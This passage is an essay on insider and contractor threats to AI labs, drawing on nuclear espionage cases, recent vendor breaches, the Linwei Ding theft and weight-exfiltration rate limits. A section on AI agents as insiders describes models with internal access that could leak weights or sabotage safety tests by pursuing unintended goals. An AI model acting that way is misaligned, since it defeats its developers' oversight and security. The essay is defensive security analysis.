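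In late 1974 FDO had more German documents than it could translate, and Khan was fluent in German and Dutch. He spent 16 days translating designs for advanced German centrifuges, without supervision, in a temporary building at Almelo known as the "brain box". He also took documents home. When he offered to have his wife help translate, FDO accepted, although she had no clearance.

*Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, gives conflicting accounts of Khan's clearance. It states in one place that he was not cleared to work on anything above "restricted", the lowest grade, and in another that he was cleared to "secret". It also records that a security officer had to retire for not telling the Joint Committee about him. Officials also assumed that anyone with a clearance could safely see technology useful for making bombs, although the clearance process had a different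 purpose. An AI lab would make a similar mistake if it took a vendor's general security certificate as proof that the vendor's staff could be trusted with model weights.

### Suspicions that nobody acted on

Accounts differ on when Khan first looked suspicious. Laufer writes that Dutch intelligence began monitoring him soon after he joined FDO, because he asked about technical matters outside his own projects. The British file records no grounds for suspicion before 1975.

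Dividing the work between companies may have helped hide one clue. In 1974 a UCN employee visiting suppliers in Germany and Switzerland learned that Khan had also been making inquiries there. According to Albright, he wondered whether FDO had started its own centrifuge project, and it did not occur to him that someone at FDO might be spying. He might have found the inquiries harder to explain if Khan had worked for UCN.

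The warnings in 1975 came largely from suppliers. In August an official at the Pakistani embassy in Belgium asked an American-owned company about a component that a Dutch firm had developed specially for URENCO. The company grew suspicious and contacted the Dutch firm, and the news reached UCN. That autumn a French company received an order that clearly drew on a UCN report. UCN officials then heard Khan asking suppliers suspicious questions at a trade fair in Basel and told the economics ministry. FDO moved him to less sensitive work in October, and he left for Pakistan in December.

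Frits Veerman, FDO's technical photographer, had also tried to raise the alarm. In mid-1975 Khan asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a review of how the state had treated him, accepts that he twice phoned FDO's parent company anonymously that year to report a foreign colleague. The ministry could not establish whether he named Khan. In 1976 Veerman told his manager he was surprised that a foreigner could see material for which he himself had gone through a security check. He spoke in general terms because he knew Khan and the manager got on well.

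In 1977 Khan wrote from Pakistan asking Veerman to photograph secret equipment. Veerman showed the letter to FDO's management. He later told the BVD that a director had said it would be dangerous for the firm if the police got the letter, and that it would be better to burn it. In October 1977 FDO applied for permission to dismiss Veerman, citing a lack of work, and he lost his job in July 1978. The national ombudsman concluded in 1986 that the dismissal was not directly connected with what he had told the BVD, but a Dutch whistleblower authority later found it plausible that his reports had played a part.

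Whatever the reason for the dismissal, FDO had a motive to keep quiet, because a contractor that reports a spy may lose its client. FDO also kept doing business with Khan. Its former lawyer recalled that prosecutors later investigated the firm for sending parts to Pakistan at Khan's request. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport* reports that they opened a similar preliminary inquiry into another Dutch supplier. An AI lab should therefore give its contractors' employees a way to report concerns to the lab without going through their own managers.

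The other URENCO governments had little control over any of this. In June 1979 a British MP asked whether the government was satisfied with security at outside laboratories working for URENCO. The minister replied that the Joint Committee had discussed the matter the week before and that the Dutch were investigating (Hansard, 1979). He described the foreign national as employed "at Almelo", although Khan's employer was in Amsterdam.

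### Greenglass and Quintana

The University of California ran Los Alamos during the war, but the Army chose the soldiers who worked in its machine shops. The Army sent Greenglass there in August 1944, although he had belonged to the Young Communist League. His shop made molds for the shaped explosive charges in the implosion bomb, so he needed drawings of those parts. The Army kept the purpose of his work from him. He testified that his wife told him the laboratory was building an atomic bomb, which she had heard from Julius Rosenberg, a Soviet agent. He then knew which drawings were worth copying.

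Six decades later, Jessica Quintana had an even narrower job at Los Alamos, working for a subcontractor that was scanning old classified documents into a searchable archive. In October 2006 police answered a call at her home and, during a drug investigation, found a flash drive of classified material and several hundred printed pages. She pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor the next year. Her lawyer said she had taken the documents home to catch up on her work, and prosecutors did not accuse her of giving them to anyone.

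She needed to scan and index documents, but the system let her do much more. In *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory*, Friedman, the Energy Department's inspector general, found that the classified computers in her room had open USB ports and stood in unlocked racks. The laboratory had bought locking racks after an earlier security failure, then decided that computers inside a vault did not need them. It also gave every user in the room access to a high-speed printer, whatever their job, and the room was so noisy that co-workers could not hear the printer running.

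Oversight was just as loose. The laboratory's purchasing staff told the subcontractor to bring its own scanners, although security rules prohibited connecting equipment the government did not own. The officer in charge of the classified network looked after about 150 users across 22 square miles and did not know about the scanning project. The federal office overseeing the laboratory had the equivalent of one and a half people to review the laboratory's systems, and they did not visit those systems.

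Friedman considered Quintana's own violations the root cause, which is fair, since she had received security training. But a locked rack would probably have stopped the copying onto the flash drive at almost no cost. Government Executive's *Energy told to tighten cybersecurity policies* (2008) reports that auditors found similar weaknesses elsewhere in the department that year.

In all three cases, somebody granted access for a limited job and checked the person only for that job. The person's actual access was wider from the start, as with Quintana, or grew because the worker was helpful and available, as with Khan. The client could assume that the contractor was supervising its own people, and the contractor could assume that the client had secured its own files. This lesson transfers almost unchanged to AI labs, because they also buy narrow services from firms they do not run and none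 of these failures depended on wartime conditions or nuclear technology.

### Who has comparable access at an AI lab

The exact access depends on each contract, but the usual possibilities are these:

| Outsider | What they may reach | What they usually cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and data-center operators | The machines that store and run the weights, including their drives and cables | Research plans and discussions |
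| Hardware suppliers | Chips, network equipment and their built-in software, before delivery and during repairs | Research documents |
| Data-labeling firms, which pay people to write and grade training examples | Instructions, examples and sometimes the answers of unreleased models | The weights |
| Outside evaluators | Unreleased models, sometimes without their usual safeguards | The weights, if they test the model through an interface |
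| Customers who host a model themselves | A copy of the weights on their own machines | The methods used to train it |
| Software and analytics vendors | Whatever data the lab sends them, such as customer records | Systems they are not connected to |

Cloud operators and hosting customers pose the greatest danger to weights. Encrypting a stored file protects it from a technician who steals a drive, but a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Confidential computing addresses this by keeping the decrypted weights in a protected part of the hardware that even the machine's operator should not be able to read. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked it fourth among the field's priorities, which suggests they did not consider the problem solved.

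A customer that hosts a model itself may have a complete copy of it. A Mistral model leaked this way in 2024, and the company blamed an employee of the customer. The US military now runs AI models on classified networks that are separate from the public internet, so the copies presumably run on machines that the developers do not control. The labs have to rely on the military's guards and clearances, though these may well be better than their own.

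Labelers and evaluators are more of a danger to methods. Labeling instructions show what a lab thinks its next model does badly and how it hopes to fix that. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extended the five security levels from weights to unpublished methods. The people consulted for the study rated leaks through human sources as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs. The study adds checks on suppliers at the third level. At the top two levels, it adds dividing work among suppliers so that each knows less, and vetting people to government standards.

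### Incidents at AI vendors in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI, a large data-labeling firm, had been running projects for Meta, Google and xAI from Google Docs that anyone with a link could open. Journalists read thousands of pages, including training instructions marked confidential and contractors' names and private email addresses. Scale AI was responsible for the sharing settings, and it responded by blocking staff from making documents public. There was no sign that a rival had used the files, but open links make it hard to know whether one did.

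That November, an attacker broke into Mixpanel, a company that measured how people used the website for OpenAI's developer services, and exported a file containing some developers' names, email addresses and approximate locations. The file contained no chats, passwords or payment details. Mixpanel discovered the intrusion and later sent OpenAI the affected data, and OpenAI stopped using the company. The intrusion was Mixpanel's failure, but OpenAI had chosen to send it names and email addresses that it didn't need to count visits.

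The next case involved a supplier's supplier, which is roughly what FDO was to URENCO. In March 2026 attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free program that many companies use to connect their software to AI models. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for leading labs, confirmed that it was among the victims. Hackers claimed to have taken a large amount of its data. Wired reported that Meta had paused its work with Mercor and that OpenAI was investigating whether its training data had been exposed. Mercor was responsible for the software it ran, but the labs may never have known that the security of their data depended on LiteLLM.

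In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group had used Claude Mythos Preview without authorization. Anthropic had released the model, which has strong hacking abilities, only to selected partners. One member of the group reportedly had access through work for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's online address from the pattern of earlier ones. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. If the report is right, the group could use the model but not copy it. The contractor's employee was responsible for misusing the access, but Anthropic also had a weakness to fix, because permission to use one model should not give access to another.

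As far as the public accounts show, someone other than the lab discovered each of these problems first. None of the accounts describes a theft of model weights. That is some evidence that labs keep vendors away from their weights, though an undetected or undisclosed theft would not appear in the news. Training instructions and customer records seem much less well protected.

### AI agents as insiders

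Labs now give internal access to AI agents as well as to people. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists what a lab's internal models can often reach: private code, training systems, safety tests, security controls and the model weights. An agent can misuse that access because somebody tricked or instructed it, because it made a mistake, or because it pursued a goal its developers did not intend. Nuclear security offers no precedent for this, because at Los Alamos only people could decide to remove a document.

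*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) points out that most government rules on insiders apply only to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover AI models. It argues that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from humans. This is reasonable as a description of the damage, since a leaked file is equally lost whether a person or a model leaked it. The paper also acknowledges that misbehavior in artificial tests does not show that a model will act the same way at work.

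Many personnel measures depend on facts about human life, so rewriting the rules to say "person or model" would not be enough. A background check looks for debts, foreign relatives and past employers, and a model has none. The threat of prison or dismissal would not obviously deter it. Copies of a model also share the same flaws, so whatever makes one copy misbehave may affect many others at once. Approval by two copies is therefore a poor substitute for two-person authorization.

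Agents are easier to manage than contractors in one respect. A lab can give an agent access to three files for ten minutes, record everything it opens and then withdraw the access, without offending anyone or slowing hiring. Experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked detailed permission systems for agents third among the field's priorities. Regulators have begun to treat models as insiders. According to Delaney and colleagues, developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must protect against theft and sabotage by models as well as by people.

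The most likely failure is giving an agent too much access, as happened with Quintana. An engineer asks an agent to fix one program and lets it use the engineer's own account, which can open thousands of others. The lab should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions its task requires, and make a named employee responsible for it.

### In-house work, staff standards or safer tasks

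A lab can bring sensitive work in-house, which lets it choose the people, see their whole record and investigate without another company's permission. The main drawbacks are the expense and the loss of flexibility. Assuming that 1,000 labelers would each cost $20,000 a year more as employees, the lab would pay an extra $20 million a year and would have to keep them busy between projects. Some work cannot be moved in-house at all, because few labs could make their own chips and an in-house evaluator is no longer independent. The move typically goes wrong when new employees receive the ordinary staff account, which may give them access to far more than they had as contractors.

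Another option is to hold contractors to the same standards as staff who have equal access. At the $1,000 assumed earlier for a middle-tier review, checking 1,000 labelers would cost $1 million. If half of them left each year, checking their replacements would cost another $500,000 a year. The contract would also have to let the lab inspect the vendor, require prompt notice of any incident and apply the same terms to the vendor's own suppliers. Such standards tend to fail when nobody checks the paperwork against what people do. FDO's assurance about Khan met the formal requirement, but nobody at UCN compared it with what he was doing. A lab that never visits its vendors would be relying on the same kind of unchecked assurance.

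The lab can also design tasks so that contractors never have access to anything sensitive. Labelers can see one example at a time without the project's name or purpose. Evaluators can question a model on the lab's servers, and an analytics vendor can receive random numbers in place of customers' names. These restrictions take engineering time and can make the work worse, because labelers who don't know the purpose may misjudge hard cases, and evaluators who can't look inside a model may miss a danger. The restrictions fail if the lab doesn't update them when the task changes. FDO originally planned to restrict Khan, a metallurgist, in this way by letting him see only metallurgical work.

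For most vendors, redesigning the task is the best first step, because it works even if the contractor's vetting is poor or a hacker takes over the contractor's account. Staff standards are necessary for people whose work requires real access, such as data-center technicians and evaluators who study a model's internals. In-house work makes most sense for the few jobs that involve moving weights or handling complete training recipes. Whichever option it chooses, the lab should name one of its own employees to approve each contractor's access, set an end date for it and review it whenever the work changes. Khan's move from metallurgy to translation should have triggered such a review.

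## Detecting a theft in time

A lab can vet its staff, limit their access and inspect its contractors, and still employ a thief. How much it loses depends partly on the detection lag, the time from the start of a theft until the victim discovers it. For the known spies in the Manhattan Project, the lag ran from about five years to more than ten. The evidence against them came mostly from Soviet telegrams, a courier's confession and an informant, and hardly any came from what security officers had noticed at Los Alamos.

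### Six detection lags

It is easier to date when a spy was identified than when he was first suspected. MI5 watched Fuchs in 1947 because of his past, but had no evidence that he had taken anything, and accounts differ on whether Dutch intelligence had doubts about Khan before 1975. Several of the other dates are also approximate. Wen Ho Lee is not included because nobody showed that he gave secrets to another country.

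| Insider | Theft began | First suspicion | Identification | Public exposure | What gave him away | Lag until identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | August 1941 | 1946–47, over his politics | September 1949 | February 1950 | Decrypted Soviet telegrams | 8 years |
| Theodore Hall | October 1944 | 1950 | 1950 | 1995–96 | Decrypted Soviet telegrams | 5½ years |
| David Greenglass | Late 1944 | 1950 | June 1950 | June 1950 | The confession of Harry Gold, a courier he shared with Fuchs | 5½ years |
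| George Koval | 1944 or 1945 | By the mid-1950s | By the mid-1950s | 2007 | FBI inquiries after he had left; later, a Russian state honor | About 10 years |
| Oscar Seborer | Between 1944 and 1946 | 1955 | 1955 | 2019 | An FBI informant | About 10 years |
| A.Q. Khan | Probably 1974 | 1975, perhaps earlier | Autumn 1975 | 1979 | Suppliers who noticed odd orders and questions | About 1 year |

By the time the FBI identified Hall, Greenglass, Koval and Seborer, all four had been out of the bomb program for about four years or more, and Koval and Seborer had left the country. Only Fuchs was still doing secret work when he was identified.

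The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, just before the FBI opened its case on Fuchs. That July, American intelligence analysts had still considered mid-1953 the most likely date. They would probably have expected a bomb sooner if they had known that the implosion design had been stolen, so the late discovery also led the government to overestimate how long its lead would last. An AI lab could make the same mistake if it planned to spend a two-year lead on careful safety testing without knowing that somebody had already copied the model and shortened that lead.

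The Dutch had the shortest lag in the table in Khan's case, but they arguably gained the least from it. Warnings reached URENCO's Dutch partner within about a year of his translation work at Almelo, yet he was still free to leave for Pakistan two months after FDO moved him to another job.

### How Venona worked

American codebreakers found Fuchs and Hall by reading the telegrams in which Soviet officers reported on them. During the war, Soviet offices in the United States sent messages home through commercial telegraph companies, and the US government kept copies. In February 1943 a small Army team at Arlington Hall in Virginia began trying to read them. The project, later named Venona, lasted until 1980.

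To encrypt a message, a Soviet clerk replaced each word with a number from a code book. He then added random digits from a one-time pad, a booklet whose only other copy was supposed to be in Moscow. He added each digit separately and ignored any carried 1. If the code for a word was 4821 and the next digits on the pad were 7396, he would send 1117, and the clerk in Moscow would subtract 7396 the same way to get 4821. Nobody without the pad can break this system, provided the digits are truly random and the clerks never reuse a page.

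In early 1942, with the German army deep inside the Soviet Union, the organization that made the pads printed more than 35,000 pages twice. The duplicates went to different offices, so two unrelated messages could contain the same random digits. If a second clerk used 7396 to encrypt the code 3054, he would send 0340. Subtracting his telegram from the first one, again digit by digit, gives 1877, which is also the difference between 4821 and 3054 because the pad's digits cancel out. An analyst who correctly guesses one of the two words can then work out the number for the other.

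The team still had to find the matching pages among a huge number of telegrams and reconstruct the code book word by word. Richard Hallock, an archaeologist serving in the Army, found the first signs of duplicate pages in 1943. In December 1946 the linguist Meredith Gardner read enough of a 1944 telegram to see that it listed leading scientists on the bomb project.

The telegram that exposed Fuchs dated from June 1944. It described a technical paper on separating uranium isotopes, which a source with a cover name had supplied in New York. In 1949 the FBI obtained the paper and found that Fuchs had written it. Someone else could have passed on a copy, but further telegrams gave personal details about the source that fitted Fuchs, including a sister in the United States. Hall was easier to identify because a telegram from November 1944 gave his real name and age. Fuchs's confession then helped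 the FBI find Gold, and Gold led it to Greenglass.

No part of this chain began with monitoring at Los Alamos. Censors there read the mail, guards checked passes, and Army agents followed some of the scientists, including Oppenheimer. They were watching for unusual behavior, but Fuchs could spy while doing his ordinary job.

Venona also depended heavily on luck. The codebreakers could eventually read about half of the messages that the KGB's New York office sent to Moscow in 1944, but only 15 percent of those from 1943 and less than 2 percent of those from 1942. No telegram they decrypted led the FBI to Koval or Seborer. The Soviets had a source at Arlington Hall, William Weisband, who told them about the Americans' progress. They could change their codes in response, but the Americans already had the earlier telegrams.

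An AI lab can't legally intercept a foreign government's messages, and it can't expect a modern spy service to repeat the Soviet mistake of reusing one-time pads. But it can apply the wider lesson, which is to look for signs of theft outside its own walls. Stolen secrets are useful only if the thief uses them or gives them to somebody, and that often leaves traces, such as a recruiter's messages, a startup's pitch or a rival that suddenly solves a hard problem. A lab should make it easy for investors, suppliers and former employees to report these signs to its security team.

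### Spies still missing from the count

*Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) points out that until 1995 the public knew of only two Soviet spies who had stolen atomic secrets from Los Alamos, Fuchs and Greenglass. The release of the Venona telegrams revealed Hall as the third, and Seborer later became the fourth.

The FBI learned from an informant in 1955 that Seborer was a spy, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The story of Oscar Seborer*, but he had already moved to the Soviet Union. The bureau had good reason to protect Morris and Jack Childs, brothers who informed on the American Communist Party from inside its leadership in an FBI operation called SOLO. Seborer's name stayed in classified files until Klehr and Haynes found it more than sixty years later. The laboratory still considers Fuchs by far the most damaging of its wartime spies.

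The real average lag is probably longer than the table suggests, because long lags tend to appear late in the record and a spy whom nobody ever discovers doesn't appear at all. In 1990, the table would have had two spies from Los Alamos, with lags of eight and five and a half years. Seborer adds a lag of about ten. Haynes and Klehr's 1999 study of Venona gives an idea of what could still be missing. They counted 349 people in the United States with secret ties to Soviet intelligence, about half of them known only by cover names that nobody had matched to a person.

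No frontier AI lab has announced that an insider stole its most advanced weights, but this is hard to interpret because thefts can take years to detect. If detection lags at AI labs resembled the wartime ones, a lab would probably still not know about a theft in 2024. Better logs should shorten the lags, but the public record doesn't go back far enough to show by how much.

### Missing plutonium and copied files

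Nuclear programs could detect stolen material much better than stolen information, because a thief who takes plutonium leaves less of it behind. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, defines 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount needed for one bomb, as a "significant quantity." It aims to detect the diversion of that much separated plutonium within one month, or within three months if the plutonium is still in used reactor fuel.

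Inspectors compare what a plant should have with what it has:

missing material = starting stock + deliveries − shipments − final stock

Suppose a plant starts the period with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50, ships 40 and ends with 101. It should have 110, so 9 kilograms are missing, slightly more than a significant quantity.

The method is weaker than this example suggests, because some plutonium sticks to pipes or ends up in waste and every measurement has some error. A large plant might process 8,000 kilograms a year. If its measurements were uncertain by 1 percent, the uncertainty would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. This is one reason inspectors also use cameras and seals. In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission could not account for roughly 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium at a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. Investigators never settled whether someone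 had stolen it or the plant had lost it during processing.

Even perfect accounting would have done almost nothing against the seven nuclear insiders, because they mainly took information. The uranium samples that Alan Nunn May passed on were far too small to show up in a stock count. Laboratories numbered their secret documents and made people sign for them, which can reveal a missing original but not notes that Fuchs wrote at home from memory.

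Copying a weights file also leaves the original on the server, unchanged, and the model works as it did before. A lab that wants something like material accounting therefore has to measure how much data leaves its servers, which is practical for weights because the files are so large.

### How long it takes to copy the weights

The time needed to copy a file depends on its size and the speed of the connection. There are 8 bits in a byte, so if *S* is the file's size in bytes and *r* is the outgoing speed in bits per second:

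*t* = 8*S* / *r*

Copying a 1-terabyte file (8 trillion bits) at 10 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed inside a data center, takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. The next table compares that speed with two slower ones.

| Outgoing speed | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Share copied after an hour | After a day | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | All of it | All of it | All of it |
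| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 4.5% | All of it | All of it |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 0.05% | 1% | 32% |

At the highest speed, a security team that responds within an hour is too late. At the lowest, a thief would have only a third of the file after a month, and that third would not run on its own. OpenAI found the recorder in its conference room after about two days. If a theft went unnoticed for as long under a 1-megabit limit, the thief would have about 2 percent of the weights.

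A limit on outgoing data only has to slow copying enough that the lab notices the theft before the copy is complete. If the lab might need 30 days to notice, it has to keep the outgoing speed below about 3 megabits a second. A cautious lab would set the limit much lower, because its 30-day estimate could be wrong.

The limit has to apply to the total data leaving the protected system. If ten servers can each send 1 megabit a second, the theft takes nine days instead of 93. A thief can also shrink the file by storing each number less precisely. A copy a quarter of the size would probably perform somewhat worse, but it would take 23 days to send.

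Ordinary business makes a low limit hard to maintain. A lab that produces a trillion tokens a day for its customers sends out about 4 terabytes of text, at roughly four bytes a token, so another terabyte might not stand out. The lab therefore needs to separate the servers that hold the weights from the systems that deliver the answers, and measure the traffic between them. It also has to move models to new data centers, which would take three months at 1 megabit a second. The lab will want a faster route for approved transfers, and that route needs the same two-person authorization that protects other access to the weights.

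Network limits do nothing to stop someone from carrying out a drive, and a one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. They also fail if one administrator can both raise the limit and switch off the alarm. They do very little to protect algorithmic secrets, because 10 megabytes of notes and code would take only 80 seconds to send at the slowest speed in the table.

### What the labs have deployed

Anthropic described this approach when it announced stronger protections in May 2025. It had introduced what it called preliminary controls on how fast data can leave the systems holding its model weights, and it could block unusual-looking traffic. The company expected to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights before anyone noticed became very difficult, even for an attacker who had already broken into other systems. Its later risk reports still excluded sophisticated insiders from the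 threats its weight protections were designed to stop.

OpenAI blocks outgoing internet connections from sensitive systems unless someone has approved them, according to a Financial Times report from July 2025. This removes many routes for sending stolen data out, although a thief may still be able to misuse an approved connection.

Google's measures are on record because prosecutors had to show that the company had tried to protect its secrets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) against the engineer Linwei Ding lists a system that monitored and logged certain transfers, logs of employees' network activity, and automatic limits on network access for staff traveling to countries such as China. Software also compared where people scanned their badges with where they logged in, and was supposed to alert the security team if someone seemed to be in two places at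 once.

None of the three companies has published its speed limits, how long it takes to respond to an alarm, or the results of a test in which somebody tried to take the weights, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table a lab is in. The Ding case shows how one of these systems performed against a real employee.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to develop software for its AI data centers, and the job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about them. According to the indictment, he uploaded such material to a personal account at intervals from May 21, 2022, until May 2, 2023.

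The official estimates of how much he took grew. The first charges, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, involved more than 500 files. The 2025 indictment raised this to more than 1,000. The Wire China, which covered the trial, reported more than 14,000 pages, of which the government said 2,425 contained trade secrets. The trade secrets concerned Google's AI chips, its network equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. The charges did not involve model weights.

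Ding had been looking for another job. Between 2021 and early 2022, a recruiter put him in touch with six companies in China, without success. In June 2022, a Beijing startup called Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He spent the following winter in China and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for AI supercomputers. He did not tell Google about either company.

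Google missed the uploads partly because Ding was entitled to read the documents, so opening them was not suspicious. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that the way Ding copied them removed identifying details that the monitoring software relied on. The software also recorded six million uploads and downloads a day, according to testimony reported by The Wire China. That would be about two billion during the year of copying, and Ding's thousand or so files would have been about one in two million. With events that rare, even a very accurate detector would have raised mostly false alarms.

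The software did detect something on December 2, 2023, when Ding uploaded more files from China. According to The Wire China, some of the 66 files contained information about Google employees, so the company worried that he might be leaving and planning to recruit colleagues. An investigator questioned him by video on December 8. Ding said he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case.

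The December 8 inquiry was Google's best chance to catch the theft. The company still had the records of the earlier uploads, but nobody found them. Nobody noticed that he was taking the call from China either. An intern had been scanning his badge at the office to make it look as if he were there, and Google did not flag the mismatch between those scans and his laptop, which was connecting from another country.

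Ding booked a one-way ticket to Beijing for January 7 and resigned on December 26. A few days later, someone outside Google told the company that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing in November. Google suspended his access, searched his network activity history, and on about December 29 found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. It had taken Google 587 days, or a little over 19 months, to detect the theft. Ding deleted thousands of files from his laptop before Google locked it, but the company already had its own records. The FBI searched his home on January 6, the day before his flight.

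In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* emphasized his application to a Shanghai talent program and said the trial evidence showed that he intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts on August 20 because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government. The theft convictions stood. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

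On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Sources disagree on the fine, which is $2,500 in Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) and $25,000 in Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

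Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official, called Google's handling of the insider threat "horrific". That seems fair for December 2023, when Google had a suspect and a year and a half of records to check, but it is a little harsh for May 2022, when the first uploads were a tiny part of the company's traffic.

The long delay may not have harmed Google much. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the secrets to anyone, and an expert working for his defense found it very implausible that the documents would let someone reproduce Google's system. Ding also needed investors, engineers and thousands of chips before he could build anything, much as the Soviets needed plutonium. These obstacles would not have protected Google if he had taken a frontier model's weights in May 2022. Even with a limit of 1 megabit per second, he could have copied a terabyte six times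 before the company found out.

The old logs were as important to Google as the outside tip. Similarly, the tip about Fuchs came from telegrams the Army had stored for years before anyone could read them. A lab that deletes its transfer records after 90 days would have found the December uploads but nothing from the main theft. Storing records for several years is cheap compared with most security measures. Labs should restrict who can read the records, because they also reveal a lot about innocent employees.

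### What early detection saves

The IAEA bases its deadlines for detecting missing nuclear material partly on how quickly a state could turn that material into a weapon. A lab can likewise base its deadlines on how soon a thief could use what he stole.

Building a bomb took years even with a stolen design. If the Americans had discovered Fuchs and Hall in early 1946, they would have had more than three years to prepare for the Soviet test. Pakistan was probably unable to build a bomb until the mid-1980s, about ten years after the first warnings about Khan. Governments could use that time to block purchases, and in 1978 Britain restricted exports of a type of power equipment that Pakistan was buying for its centrifuges. Governments acted slowly and Pakistan succeeded anyway, but they could still respond to a theft they discovered late.

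Someone who steals weights and already has chips might be running the model within hours. The loss may be complete on the first day, and the model may stay dangerous for years. A lab that discovers the theft quickly can still warn the government, help software companies fix flaws the model could exploit, and shut the thief out before the lab trains a successor. It may even recover the only stolen copy if the thief hasn't left the building. But it can't count on this, so the lesson that slow counterintelligence is still worthwhile is misleading when applied to weights. The lab should put most of its effort into preventing and slowing the copying, and its alarm should reach someone at any hour who has the authority to cut the connection.

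The nuclear lesson applies well to research secrets, because the thief usually takes them over a long period. Suppose an insider stays for four years and could take one valuable method a month, or 48 in all. If the lab catches him after three months, he gets three. If it takes 19 months, as it did with Ding, he gets 19 and the other 29 are safe. If it takes eight years, as it did with Fuchs, he gets all 48. The later methods are also likely to be worth more to a rival, since the older ones go out of date.

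An alarm that checks each transfer separately is poorly suited to detecting this kind of theft. Ding uploaded nearly 600 documents between May and July 2022, 55 of which the government later called trade secrets. If every three months Google had added up what each person with access to its chip designs sent to personal accounts, it might have caught him that August, when he had copied only about half of the files.

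## Investigating suspects without targeting nationality or dissent

Google questioned Linwei Ding in December 2023 and closed the case too soon. Investigators can also fail by settling on one suspect too early and ignoring others. The US government made that mistake with Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American citizen who wrote weapons simulation code at Los Alamos. Lee had broken security rules on a huge scale, but for years the FBI tried to prove a different offense.

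Randy Bellows, a federal prosecutor, led a review of the case and reported to the attorney general in May 2000. The Federation of American Scientists (2001) described his report as a case study in how not to investigate espionage and quoted its finding that the government had wasted "years investigating the wrong crime".

### How the inquiry narrowed to Lee

In 1995 American intelligence obtained a Chinese document containing secret information about the W-88, a compact warhead for submarine missiles. A panel of weapons experts concluded that China had acquired a limited amount of secret American information. *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, a chapter of the Bellows report, explains that Energy Department officials overstated this finding to the FBI. The mistake shrank the list of suspects, because far more people and sites could have leaked the limited information the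 panel described.

The Energy Department then ran its own search for the source. The FBI knew much more about catching spies and could have taken over, but it lent one agent and waited for the result. In eight months, the department's only investigator and the FBI agent made a total of four trips and interviewed three people besides local security officers.

The investigators started sensibly enough at Los Alamos by listing 70 employees who had traveled to China, then picking out those who had also had access to the W-88. The FBI agent thought a larger investigation had to follow, and he wrote a plan for it. He wanted to interview the experts, establish when and where the information had been available, find out when China got it, and check who had access at six other sites. Only then would investigators ask who had the opportunity and a motive.

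The department's intelligence office cut all of the agent's recommendations for further work from the final report to the FBI, along with a warning that investigators still had to check other sites. It also dropped a third suspect without any new evidence. An earlier version had been marked "pending", but the final one was marked "closed" and named Lee and his wife, Sylvia, as "the most logical suspects". The agent never saw the final version, although his name was on the cover. The inquiry had also left out the entire Livermore laboratory because a scientist there misunderstood a question.

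Two days after receiving the report, the FBI opened a full investigation of only the Lees. Bellows's team wrote that the inquiry had become a funnel when it should have been a sieve that left several suspects. A senior agent who later arrived in Albuquerque called the report "a piece of junk" and thought there could easily be 300 suspects.

Until then, the Albuquerque office had accepted the inquiry "as if it were found truth", according to another chapter released by the US Department of Justice. Agents interviewed a few of the people behind the analysis, but those agents lacked clearance for nuclear weapons data and did not know the background. An AI lab could easily make the same mistake by sending a former police officer to ask about a training method without a researcher who understands it.

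### What Lee did with the files

Lee did take weapons files. According to the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001), he collected them on the laboratory's secure computers and moved them to an unsecured system accessible from the internet. Between 1993 and 1997 he copied them onto portable tapes, seven of which went missing. The files totaled more than 800 megabytes, the equivalent of over 400,000 pages.

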